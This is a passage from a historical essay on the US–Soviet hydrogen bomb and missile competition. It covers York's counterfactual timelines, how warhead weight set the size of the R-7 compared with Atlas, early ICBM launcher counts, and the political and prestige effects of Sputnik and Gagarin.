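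Bethe, who by 1952 considered the hydrogen bomb inevitable because it looked workable, wanted a postponement for a different reason. He wrote to Dean in September that the test date of 1 November was too close to the presidential election. *Weekly document bethe argues against mike test 1952* (2012) reproduces the letter. Truman would have welcomed a short technical delay but refused to order one, and the Mike test took place three days before the vote. Bush told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that testing without first trying for an agreement had been a grave mistake.

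### York's alternative worlds

In his article, and at greater length in his book *The Advisors* (1976), York tried to work out how the United States would have fared if it had decided in 1950 not to build the Super. He assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint, and that the United States would go on improving its fission and boosted bombs. The United States would therefore have had King by November 1952 at the latest. The Soviet Union would still have tested the layer cake in August 1953, which would have brought it level with the United States but not ahead.

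York thought that test would have set off an American crash programme with even broader support than the real one. If the programme had taken as long as the real one did after Truman's order, the United States would have tested its first staged bomb in April 1956. York thought the country might have tested one by September 1955, because it would have had much better computers and the results of a boosted test. He then considered two possible dates for the Soviet staged bomb.

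| | First American staged test | First Soviet staged test | Leader and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, 3 years |
| York's "most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | United States, roughly 1 to 3 years |
| York's "worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between United States by 2 months and Soviet Union by 5 months |

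York thought that even a five-month Soviet lead would not have mattered much. A country usually needs several years after a successful test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. In the meantime, its fission bombs would have been enough to deter an attack. Waiting might also have delayed the staged bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York thought they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, though he put the odds of their stopping the weapon at much less than even.

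York's "most probable" alternative now looks less likely than he thought. He assumed a later Soviet bomb because he believed that Mike had shown Soviet physicists that a much better design existed, and that they might have learned something about how it worked from the fallout. But Soviet physicists were already looking for a two-stage design before Mike, and they seem to have reached it by way of the layer cake, which they would have built anyway. The American tests may have had more influence on how large a bomb Soviet officials wanted than on the physics. Without explosions of 10 and 15 megatons to match, those officials might have been content for longer with a bomb of under a megaton. No document settles that, so the worst case is the safer one to use.

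York's worst-case timetable depends on the Americans inventing the staged bomb on schedule. Allowing the usual twenty months from idea to test, they would have needed the idea between January and August 1954, five to twelve months after the Soviet layer cake test. They actually found it about a year after Truman's order, but with help from George, a test that York describes as a response to the first Soviet bomb. They also had to give up the Classical Super first, and a small programme might still have been pursuing it in 1953. A breakthrough a year later than York's latest date would have put the United States about a year and a half behind.

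### What Stalin would have done

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the new weapon could do and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and exploited it either way. Sakharov was a young physicist who did not sit in on Stalin's decisions, but the Soviet orders fit his account. Tamm's team had the main ideas for the layer cake well before Truman's decision. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high-priority Soviet effort to the successful August 1949 test. Truman's announcement may have hastened the formal Soviet order of February 1950, but it cannot explain the work already under way. The historian David Holloway came to much the same conclusion as Sakharov in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

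Sakharov's judgement of Stalin's intentions is strong evidence that an American renunciation in 1950 would not have brought about a Soviet one. It weakens York's argument much less, because York already assumed that Stalin would cheat or refuse. To refute York, one must also show that Stalin would have gained something important by going ahead alone, such as the power to intimidate American allies for a year or two. Sakharov's judgement does not establish that. The Joint Chiefs' fears about morale are more relevant, and York's comparison of arsenals does not address them.

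Bundy and the historian Barton Bernstein both wrote in the 1980s about the test ban proposed in 1952 as a possible missed chance. It was a real chance only if Soviet leaders would have accepted it. That autumn they expected to test the layer cake the following March, so a ban on all fusion tests would have required them to give up a nearly finished weapon while the Americans gave up an experiment. Stalin would almost certainly have refused. His death on 5 March 1953 makes the question harder, because if the Americans had postponed Mike, Stalin's successors could still have accepted the offer. They tested the layer cake five months later, and Prime Minister Georgy Malenkov boasted about the hydrogen bomb four days before the test, but nobody had offered them anything. The megaton limit would have let them keep the layer cake, and there is no evidence of how they would have answered it.

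The United States would have lost little by asking in 1952. Mike was an experiment, and planners expected that it would take about eighteen months after a successful test to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile. A six-month postponement would still have left the United States more than two years ahead of the Soviet staged bomb.

Waiting from 1950 was the riskier choice, partly because of missiles. The Air Force sped up Atlas in 1954 because it expected a light hydrogen warhead powerful enough to destroy a target even if the missile missed by miles. If the United States had first tested a staged bomb in 1956 or 1957, it might have had the bombers and fission weapons to deter an attack, as York argued, but it might still have fallen well behind in ICBMs.

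## First to test and first to deploy intercontinental missiles

The Soviet Union flew an ICBM over a long distance fifteen months before the United States did. But at the end of 1962 it had about 30 ICBM launchers, and the United States had about 200. Much of the reason is that Soviet engineers had to settle the size of their rocket in 1953 and 1954, when their country's only hydrogen bomb was the layer cake. The Americans settled the size of Atlas at about the same time, but they already knew that much lighter bombs were coming.

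### Two missiles ordered in the same week

The American project was older. In January 1951 the Air Force hired Convair, an aircraft company, to spend six months and $500,000 studying a long-range missile. According to Neufeld, the Air Force wanted a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time.

For the next three years the Air Force was in no hurry. In 1953 its headquarters staff and its research command compromised on a plan that would have put the missile into service in 1965. According to Neufeld, Colonel John Sutherland, a staff officer who dealt with missiles, argued that they were just another type of aircraft and that push-button war was many years away. Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who ran the research command, asked how anyone could fail to see that a weapon promising to carry hydrogen bombs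 more than 5,000 miles was revolutionary.

The United States also needed an intercontinental missile less than the Soviet Union did. At the end of 1957 it had about 1,600 bombers for strategic missions, many of which could use bases near Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States, and Norris and Cochran's *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) puts its strategic bomber force that year at 53 aircraft.

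Stalin's decree of February 1953 covered both ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, which fly like pilotless aircraft. Siddiqi notes that the decree put Korolev in charge of the work. The ballistic version was to weigh up to 170 tonnes and carry a 3-tonne warhead 8,000 kilometres, according to Missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile R-7 ( 8K71 ) / R-7A ( 8K74 )*. The United States began with a similar payload requirement of 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes).

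The United States and the Soviet Union also committed to developing intercontinental missiles at almost the same time. On 14 May 1954, General Thomas White gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority. Six days later, the Soviet government ordered full development of the R-7.

### How the bomb set the size of the rocket

In October 1953, two months after the layer-cake test, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear project, Vyacheslav Malyshev, told Korolev's bureau to make room for a hydrogen charge of about three tonnes. The rest of the warhead brought the load to 5.5 tonnes. RussianSpaceWeb reports that this cut the planned rocket's range to 5,500 kilometres, too short to reach the main American targets. The weight should not have surprised anyone, since the government's original specification for the layer cake, quoted by Goncharov, had allowed a bomb of up to 5 tonnes.

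Korolev's engineers therefore designed a bigger rocket. The R-7 weighed 280 tonnes when fuelled, including 253 tonnes of propellant, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The extra 2.5 tonnes of warhead had added 110 tonnes to the rocket's weight. A long-range rocket is mostly propellant, and it burns much of this just to lift the rest, so for a given range and type of engine, its total weight rises roughly in proportion to its load. The early Soviet design needed about 57 tonnes of rocket for each tonne of warhead, and the R-7 needed about 51.

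The American warhead got lighter instead. According to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, the research command learned in 1952 that the weight would soon fall from 7,000 to 3,000 pounds without any loss of yield. Military Wiki says the estimate fell from 8,000 to 3,000 pounds after the nuclear tests of early 1954. Both accounts could be right if weapons designers predicted the reduction in 1952 and the tests confirmed it. In January 1955 the Air Force gave Convair a contract for a missile of about 250,000 pounds (113 tonnes).

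The bomb in the first operational Atlas was lighter still. *SM-65 Atlas Inter-Continental Ballistic Missile System 1956-1965* gives its weight as about 1,660 pounds (750 kilograms) and its yield as up to 1.44 megatons. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a 1.4-megaton bomb does the same damage about four times as far away as a 20-kiloton one. The guidance was therefore easier to build, because the Air Force no longer had to land a warhead within 1,500 feet.

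The Soviet Union got its own staged bomb too late to change the R-7 much. A Soviet report of April 1956, in the Wilson Center's archive, compares the layer-cake charge intended for the missile with one based on the staged bomb tested the previous November. The new charge weighed 2,900 kilograms rather than 3,400 and was expected to yield 2 megatons rather than 1.5. Switching to it would add 200 to 300 kilometres to the missile's range, but the R-7 was only a year from its first flight, too late for a redesign to take advantage of the half-tonne saving. If the Soviet Union had tested a staged bomb three years earlier, when the Americans tested theirs, Korolev could have planned a much smaller rocket.

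| | R-7 | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| First design study ordered | February 1953 | January 1951 |
| Full development or top priority | 20 May 1954 | 14 May 1954 |
| Warhead weight first planned | 3 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes |
| Warhead weight after revision | 5.5 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |
| Fuelled weight of the missile | 280 tonnes | About 118 tonnes |
| Propellants | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | Kerosene and liquid oxygen |
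| Time to prepare for launch | About 10 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Most launchers in service | 6 | About 130 |
| First missile on alert | 15 December 1959 | 31 October 1959 |

The Atlas preparation time comes from Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, and is less certain than the weights. The two alert dates are the same ones used earlier, and it is still unclear what counted as being on alert.

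### Why the R-7 flew first

The R-7 was big because it had to carry a heavy warhead, but that does not explain why it flew a long distance so early. The R-7 that failed in May 1957 flew normally for 70 seconds, according to the official report that Siddiqi describes. A second broke up in July after an electrical fault made it roll. Flights on 21 August and 7 September succeeded, and R-7s then put two satellites into orbit before the end of the year.

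Korolev's team had launched the whole missile from the start, whereas Convair tested Atlas in steps. The first version, Atlas A, had no sustainer, the central engine that keeps burning after the boosters shut down. According to Lethbridge's *Atlas A Fact Sheet*, Convair launched eight of these short-range missiles between June 1957 and June 1958. Four succeeded, but even a perfect flight could not have matched the range of the R-7's flight to Kamchatka, so part of the fifteen-month lag came from the American decision to test in steps.

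The R-7 was still unreliable in 1958. The Soviet Union used it that year in five attempts to launch satellites and Moon probes, and only one, Sputnik 3, succeeded. By the end of the year, the Americans had flown Atlas over its full range. In September 1959 a Strategic Air Command crew fired an Atlas about 8,300 kilometres from California to a point near Wake Island in the Pacific.

### A good launcher and a poor weapon

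Korolev's engineers designed the R-7 to carry a heavy bomb, and that lifting power made it an excellent space launcher. Its descendants still carry crews into orbit. As a weapon it had several faults, and its size made most of them worse.

Crews had to load some 250 tonnes of propellant before they could fire the R-7, and Air Power Australia gives 24 hours as the longest it could stand fuelled. Atlas also used liquid oxygen, so the R-7's heavy warhead does not explain the choice of propellant. But Atlas was small enough for crews to store it on its side in a shelter and raise it for launch, and later to keep it upright in a silo. The R-7 needed a large open pad with a deep pit to carry away the exhaust, and Military Periscope notes that the missile's designers never intended it for silos.

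The R-7 also had trouble reaching the United States. Its range with the full warhead was 8,000 to 8,800 kilometres. New York is about 9,500 kilometres from the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, but only about 7,100 from Plesetsk, in the northern forest. The Soviet Union therefore had to build a second complex at Plesetsk, with its own pads, fuel stores and railway. The improved R-7A carried a lighter warhead further, which made the pads at Tyuratam more useful for war.

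The missile would typically have missed by 2.5 to 5 kilometres, which was accurate enough against a city with a warhead of several megatons. Against bomber bases, its slow countdown was a bigger problem than its inaccuracy, because the bombers would probably have taken off before it launched. American bombers could also have easily destroyed its few large launch pads, which were at two known sites.

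The Soviet government dealt with these faults mainly by building few R-7s. It had authorised work on a successor, the R-16, in December 1956, five months before the R-7 first flew. A rival design bureau under Mikhail Yangel developed the new missile.

The Soviet Union built few R-7s, but it could make missiles by the hundred, and for the time being it made ones that could hit Europe. In November 1953 Malyshev had proposed putting a nuclear warhead on a shorter-range rocket, the R-5, to reach Europe, the Middle East and Japan. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 350 to 450 launchers for missiles of this kind within two years. They agreed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* that the current Soviet ICBM force was a grave danger to some American cities but only a limited threat to American nuclear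 forces.

### The R-16 and the launch-pad disaster

The R-16 weighed about 141 tonnes, half as much as the R-7, and could carry a bomb of 5 to 6 megatons 11,000 kilometres. Progress in bomb design had made the smaller rocket possible. It burned UDMH fuel with nitric acid, two liquids that ignite on contact and, unlike liquid oxygen, do not boil away at ordinary temperatures. A crew could therefore fuel the missile in a crisis and keep it waiting. Sources disagree on how long. Air Power Australia gives up to 30 days, while The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives only a few, because the acid ate away the seals in the pumps and valves. The lower figure is more plausible for the early missiles, which normally sat unfuelled in hangars.

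The same liquids could make a mistake deadly. On 24 October 1960, technicians at Tyuratam were repairing the first R-16 on its pad with the tanks full. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, had kept the work going instead of having the missile drained. An electrical fault fired the second-stage engine, which burned through the first stage below it. Between 60 and 150 people died, including Nedelin, according to The Space Review. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not publish the details of the accident until 1989.

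The disaster delayed the R-16 by months. The missile first flew on 2 February 1961 and entered service on 1 November. Even if the Soviet Union had deployed it three or four months sooner, it would probably have had only a couple of dozen launchers in the middle of 1962, while the United States already had 57 at the end of 1961. The plan to pass over the R-7, a poor weapon, and wait for the R-16 set the Soviet Union back more than the disaster did, because it left the country with a few R-7s as its only ICBMs for almost two years.

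The first R-16s were still exposed because crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fuel them in the open. Yangel's bureau then developed a silo version, which entered service in July 1963. Its silos were in groups of three, close enough to share fuelling equipment, so a single American missile might have destroyed all three.

### Polaris and Minuteman

The Americans built their first missile in numbers but replaced it almost at once. Its successors used solid fuel, a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidiser that the makers cast inside the missile. Crews did not have to pump in fuel or oxidiser and could leave the missile ready to fire for months.

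Polaris was a solid-fuel missile for submarines. Norris and Cochran date its first patrol, by the *George Washington*, to 15 November 1960. Each submarine carried sixteen missiles with 600-kiloton warheads. An early Polaris could fly only about 2,200 kilometres, so it was not an ICBM, but a submarine could bring it within range and was very hard to find. At the end of 1960, the Navy had 32 Polaris missiles on two submarines, and the Air Force had twelve ICBMs.

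Minuteman was the land-based counterpart, an ICBM of about 30 tonnes with a warhead of roughly one megaton. Its low weight made it easy to put in an underground silo, and the silos were far enough apart that an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. The first Minuteman went on alert in Montana on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and twenty were in service by 11 December.

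The Air Force had meant to keep the first operational Atlas model until 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but took the last of those missiles off alert in October 1964. The last Atlas of any model followed in April 1965, as did Titan I, another liquid-fuelled ICBM that had entered service only three years earlier. The United States had paid for more than 180 launchers that it used for only a few years, but they gave it a sizeable force while the Soviet Union was still waiting for the R-16. The Soviet Union avoided much of this expense by building so few R-7s.

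### How many launchers each side had

The counts below come from an early edition of the compilation that Norris and Cochran revised in 1997. They include launchers under repair and leave out those used only for tests.

| End of year | United States | Soviet Union | What the Soviet force consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 6 | 0 | None counted |
| 1960 | 12 | 4 | 4 R-7 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 | 4 R-7, 6 R-16 |
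| 1962 | 203 | 30 | 4 R-7, 26 R-16 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 | 4 R-7, 64 R-16, 12 R-9 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 4 R-7, 153 R-16, 23 R-9 |

The R-9 was a smaller missile from Korolev's bureau that still used liquid oxygen. The American Minuteman force grew from 20 launchers at the end of 1962 to about 700 two years later, reflecting decisions about force size as well as technical progress.

The early figures are so small that a difference of two or three launchers doesn't mean much. The National Park Service counts three Atlas missiles deployed in October 1959, rather than six. The table also omits the single R-7 pad finished in December 1959 and the two R-7 pads at Tyuratam, which served for both tests and war. Military Periscope dates the R-7's first operational capability to 1961.

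Sources disagree more about the later Soviet force. Norris and Cochran give a peak of 197 R-16 launchers in 1965, with 128 in the open and 69 in hardened sites. The Space Review gives 202, and the edition used for the table gives 186. In an estimate published by the State Department, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers of all types by the middle of 1964, including 20 to 25 at Tyuratam. Without the Tyuratam launchers, the total is roughly 180 to 215, so they expected the Soviet Union to reach the table's 1964 figure about six months earlier than the table shows.

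Russian Warrior's *The Strategic Rocket Forces* lists 50 Soviet ICBMs for 1961 and 75 for 1962, several times the numbers in the table, but gives no source. The 1961 figure matches the US Air Force's dissent from that September's estimate and probably comes from Western guesses from the time. Norris and Cochran warn that their Soviet figures are tentative. They relied mainly on American government documents, and the agencies that wrote them often disagreed because of secrecy, different ways of counting and rivalry.

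The United States deployed a large force first, however these disputes are resolved. The Soviet Union matched the American total for 1961 about two years later, in 1963. It matched the 1962 total during 1965, between two and three years later, and the 1964 total only in 1968. The Soviet Union had gone from slightly behind in bombs to slightly ahead in rocket flights, but the American lead in deployed missiles grew from about two years to four.

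## Sputnik, Gagarin and the politics of coming second

In late August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had a missile able to reach any part of the world, and the foreign press gave it fairly little attention. Thirty-eight days later the same type of rocket put Sputnik, a metal ball with a radio inside, into orbit, and newspapers everywhere treated it as a turning point. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, stresses how visible the satellite was. People could pick up its signal on their radios and look for it through binoculars, but they had to trust the Soviet announcement about the missile.

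The United States launched its own satellite within four months of Sputnik. That lag was far shorter than the one in hydrogen bombs and mattered much less to the military balance, but it had large political effects.

| Event | Date | Days since the Soviet first |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | 0 |
| Sputnik 2 | 3 November 1957 | 30 |
| Vanguard explodes on launch | 6 December 1957 | 63 |
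| Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 119 |
| Gagarin orbits the Earth | 12 April 1961 | 0 |
| Shepard reaches space | 5 May 1961 | 23 |
| Kennedy proposes a Moon landing | 25 May 1961 | 43 |
| Glenn orbits the Earth | 20 February 1962 | 314 |

### From Sputnik to Explorer

Sputnik 2 carried a 508-kilogram payload, including a dog called Laika. NASA's history of its own origins describes the spacecraft as a hasty combination of a satellite and a dog capsule from earlier research rockets.

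The first American attempt came thirty-three days later. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Vanguard, the American satellite project, had already scheduled a rocket test for December, but its main satellite was not due until the following March. After Sputnik the test became a national event. Barnhart reports that the administration refused another delay, although scientists warned of technical problems. The rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik", and Khrushchev offered the Americans technical help under a programme for underdeveloped countries.

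Eisenhower had another rocket available. On 8 October he had asked that the Army prepare its Jupiter-C to launch a satellite, but according to NASA's history the order did not reach the Army's rocket centre in Alabama until 8 November, after Sputnik 2. The Army launched Explorer 1 84 days later. The satellite weighed about 14 kilograms, a sixth as much as Sputnik 1, and carried an instrument that detected the radiation belts around the Earth. Barnhart notes that the Army could have launched a satellite as early as 1956 if the government had chosen its rocket over the Navy's. The 119-day lag behind Sputnik 1 therefore came mostly from American priorities and hardly at all from limits in American engineering.

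### What people inferred from a satellite

People outside the Soviet Union could not inspect its missile factories or check its economic statistics, so they used Sputnik as a guide to both. In 1959 the U.S. Information Agency, which ran American publicity abroad, reported that space had become "an index, or symbol, in judging national achievement". Some of the conclusions people drew were sound, but most went well beyond the evidence.

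The soundest conclusion drawn from Sputnik was that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted at a National Security Council (1957) meeting on 10 October that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had thought. Eisenhower had said much the same in public the day before.

Sputnik's launch showed almost nothing about whether a Soviet missile could hit its target. Eisenhower pointed out at his press conference that a missile could always land in its target area because "you can make target areas the size you please" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). A warhead also had to survive the return through the atmosphere, which Sputnik did not, and the R-7's dummy warhead had broken up on the way down in August. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, nevertheless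 declared that the Russians now had the ultimate weapon "beyond a doubt", though they would not have one on alert for another two years.

Many people also took Sputnik's weight as a sign that Soviet technology was ahead in general. The satellite on the December Vanguard weighed only 3.5 pounds, about 1.6 kilograms. But the R-7 could lift so much because it was designed to carry the heavy Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sputnik itself held little more than a simple transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks.

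*Star of Hope*, a chapter from Cornell University Press, describes how Americans took the launch as evidence of weakness in their schools and political will as well as their defences. The argument about schools was weak, because Korolev was 50 and had finished his studies around 1930. His rocket was some evidence of the quality of Soviet technical education a generation earlier, but very little of what Soviet children were learning in 1957. American studies from the mid-1950s had found that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists a year as the United States, which was a better reason for concern and did not depend on Sputnik.

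Soviet officials wanted foreigners to draw conclusions about communism from Sputnik. The day after the launch, Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, credited "the new socialist society", according to the text reprinted by Nebraska Studies. Allen Dulles of the CIA told the National Security Council that this message was aimed at poorer countries. Sputnik showed that the Soviet state could concentrate talent and money on a priority project, but not that it could supply its people with ordinary goods. A Soviet workman complained that without sputniks the government could halve the price of overcoat cloth, according to *The Practical Values of Space Exploration*, a report for the American Congress.

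### What the surveys found

Politicians and journalists in the United States were much more alarmed than the public. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls at a Washington seminar a year after Sputnik, and *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records his findings. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. Afterwards, Gallup found that only about half were surprised by it, and that half of a sample in Washington and Chicago saw it as a blow to American prestige. Sixty per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance.

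The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% of its sample thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% believed the country could launch a satellite within thirty days of the Soviet one. When Gallup asked how the Russians had done it, 30% said they worked harder, 20% credited German scientists and 15% credited better organisation. Michael concluded that any trauma had been in Washington.

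People do not always admit their fears to an interviewer. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst, found no evidence of panic but sensed some misgivings behind the unconcern in New Jersey. However, *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, which draws on newspapers and readers' letters, also finds mixed reactions rather than a single story of panic. In 1961, when Gallup first asked Americans which country was ahead in space, 38% named the United States, 38% named the Soviet Union and 24% were unsure.

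Foreign opinion changed more. Within two weeks of the launch, the U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more anxious. By July 1959, according to the agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959), most people abroad thought the two countries were about even in space. Western Europeans still trusted American science and technology more overall, but Indians now tended to see the Soviet Union as the world's scientific leader. The agency thought American satellites had restored some confidence, but not the pre-Sputnik assumption of a wide American lead.

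Barnhart cites a 1960 poll in which 59% of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and only 18% expected the United States to. In Britain, 48% expected a Soviet lead. These results look worse for the Americans than the 1959 report does, but they are predictions. The Soviet Union had also hit the Moon with a probe in September 1959 and photographed its far side the next month.

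### Eisenhower's reasons for calm

Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He had expected something like it. Dulles reminded the National Security Council that the intelligence agencies had predicted a year earlier that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite at any time after November 1957. The launch came about a month before that. Eisenhower also thought American bombers were enough to deter an attack. He had given missiles top priority and satellites a much lower one, and he said nobody had ever asked him for money to speed up the American satellite.

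Eisenhower also had a reason for calm that he could not explain in public. Countries controlled the airspace above their territory, but no rule settled how high that control extended. The United States wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders might have treated them as intruders. Hall's *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* links this problem to Open Skies, Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let the two countries photograph each other from the air, which Soviet leaders had rejected.

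A scientific satellite could get around the problem because it could cross every country openly and set a precedent for other satellites. The policy paper behind the American satellite decision of May 1955 recommended reconnaissance satellites as well as a scientific one. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955) presented the scientific satellite to the public as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a multinational research project.

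Sputnik set the precedent for satellites flying over other countries. Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", and Eisenhower responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite. The next day Eisenhower assured reporters that useful surveillance from space was a long way off. The day after that, Quarles told the National Security Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation on Earth and that nobody had protested. In February 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, brought him a plan for a satellite that would circle the Earth three times and then send its film down in a capsule, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958).

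Barnhart thinks Eisenhower may have seen an advantage in letting the Soviet Union go first. However, Quarles made his remark after the launch, and "unintentionally" refers to the Russians, so it is poor evidence that the United States planned to lose. Using a Navy research rocket made the satellite look civilian and kept it from interfering with the missile programmes. Eisenhower accepted the risk of coming second, but he does not seem to have wanted that outcome.

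Eisenhower's reassurances did not work well, partly because he could not mention the spy satellites. Democrats saw an opportunity. Lyndon Johnson, who led them in the Senate, began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch, and his aide George Reedy thought the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water". The outgoing defense secretary, Charles Wilson, compared the Democrats' reaction to that of "heavy drinkers hearing a cork pop".

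### How much Sputnik changed

Eisenhower told his officials on 10 October to stick to the existing satellite plan, two days after he had asked for the Army's rocket. Over the next year he gave way on much more. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for defence, mainly to speed up missiles, and admitted that two-thirds of the money was more to calm public opinion than to meet a real need. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that the National Security Council put satellites on the same top-priority list as Atlas in early 1958.

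The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to manage space and missile-defence projects that the armed services had been fighting over. Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run the whole space programme, because he feared that a separate agency would spend too much on glamorous flights. He then accepted the case for a civilian agency and signed the act creating NASA on 29 July. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff, which no one had planned to turn into a space agency before Sputnik. Eisenhower and NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, both later said that the reason for the change was psychological.

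The National Defense Education Act followed in September and provided about $1 billion over four years, largely for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957), a National Archives teaching page, presents both acts as results of Sputnik. That description fits the creation of NASA better than it fits the education act. The education act's sponsors, Carl Elliott and Lister Hill, had wanted federal money for education well before the launch, but disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control had blocked such bills for years. After Sputnik, they could present an old proposal as a defence measure.

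The main historians of the Sputnik crisis emphasise different parts of it. Walter McDougall, in *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), sees Sputnik as the start of the American government's lasting control over technological progress, despite Eisenhower's resistance. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), thinks Eisenhower judged the military danger correctly but failed to reassure the country. Yanek Mieczkowski, in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), defends Eisenhower's refusal to treat space as the measure of national prestige.

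These views of what Sputnik caused are compatible. The reconnaissance satellite and big missile programmes were already under way, and Sputnik brought them money and urgency. It also gave education campaigners the votes they had lacked. ARPA and NASA are the clearest cases of institutions that might not have existed without Sputnik, or would at least have come later and looked different.

### Gagarin and the choice of the Moon

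The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* (1959) shows officials adding Mercury, the American crewed programme, to the top-priority list two years before Gagarin flew. NASA might have put Shepard into space first. After a chimpanzee's flight in January 1961 revealed problems with the rocket, NASA flew an extra test without a crew on 24 March. If it had launched Shepard that day instead, he would have reached space nineteen days before Gagarin, although Gagarin would still have been the first person in orbit.

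Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the country was losing prestige, so Gagarin's flight put him in an awkward position. About a week later, Cuban forces defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that such projects could bring prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal.

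The Moon suited this purpose because a landing needed a far bigger rocket than either country had. Wernher von Braun, who designed the Army's rockets, told Johnson that the Russians would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as their current one. The Soviets' lead in lifting power, which had let them launch Sputnik and Gagarin first, would therefore matter much less. The United States had also begun work on a large rocket, Saturn, in 1958.

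Kennedy went before Congress to propose a Moon landing twenty days after Shepard's fifteen-minute flight, which was still the only American spaceflight. In a Gallup poll that May, 58% opposed spending $40 billion on a landing and 33% were in favour. The Apollo programme eventually cost about $25 billion. Barnhart puts American spending on space and technology at over 4% of the federal budget at its peak, and Apollo was the largest part of that.

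Some of this money might have gone into space anyway. Before Kennedy's decision, *The Practical Values of Space Exploration* forecast that the government would spend $30 billion to $50 billion on civilian and military space programs in the 1960s. But Eisenhower had said that he would not "hock his jewels" to send people to the Moon, so a president who shared his views would probably have spent less, and on different things. Gagarin's flight influenced Kennedy's choice more than Sputnik influenced most of the 1958 reforms.

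### Prestige as a motive

Barnhart argues that the space race was mainly a race for prestige. In her definition, a country has prestige when people believe that everyone else admires it too. An achievement therefore brings prestige only if a wide audience sees it, understands it and knows that others have seen it. She expects the leading country to be slow to compete, because it likes things as they are, and then to spend too much once a close rival threatens its position. The rival's first success largely determines what they compete over.

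Eisenhower wanted to compete on the strength of the dollar and American trade and industry, but he could not persuade the press that these were an adequate response to Sputnik. By 1960 the United States had launched more and better satellites than the Soviet Union, but it still got little credit. Kennedy complained to his advisers that people told him the country led the world with an expensive particle accelerator at Stanford, and he couldn't even remember what it was. In 1962 he told them that everything NASA did should help reach the Moon before the Russians, and that otherwise he was "not that interested in space".

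Barnhart also thinks a race is more likely when the rival looks nearly equal in other respects. She says the Soviet Union matched American thermonuclear weapons in nine months, a figure that counts the layer cake as a hydrogen bomb. That may be the right way to count for her argument, since Soviet prestige depended more on what people believed about the Soviet Union than on the physics.

The records leave little doubt that American leaders cared about prestige, but it is much less clear that they gained influence from it. Jonathan Mercer, a political scientist, calls international prestige an illusion and doubts that it has much effect on who gets their way. The best evidence against him in Barnhart's account is that French support for neutrality in the Cold War rose from 39% to 57% in the year to October 1958. But France went through a political collapse that spring and brought Charles de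 Gaulle back to power, so Sputnik can hardly explain the whole change. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told the National Security Council within a week of Sputnik's launch that he expected no quick shifts among members of the United Nations. The U.S. Information Agency's *Effect of the Moon Landing on Opinions in Six Countries* (1969) found that Apollo improved American standing in science and space, but better standing does not necessarily lead other governments to change their policies.

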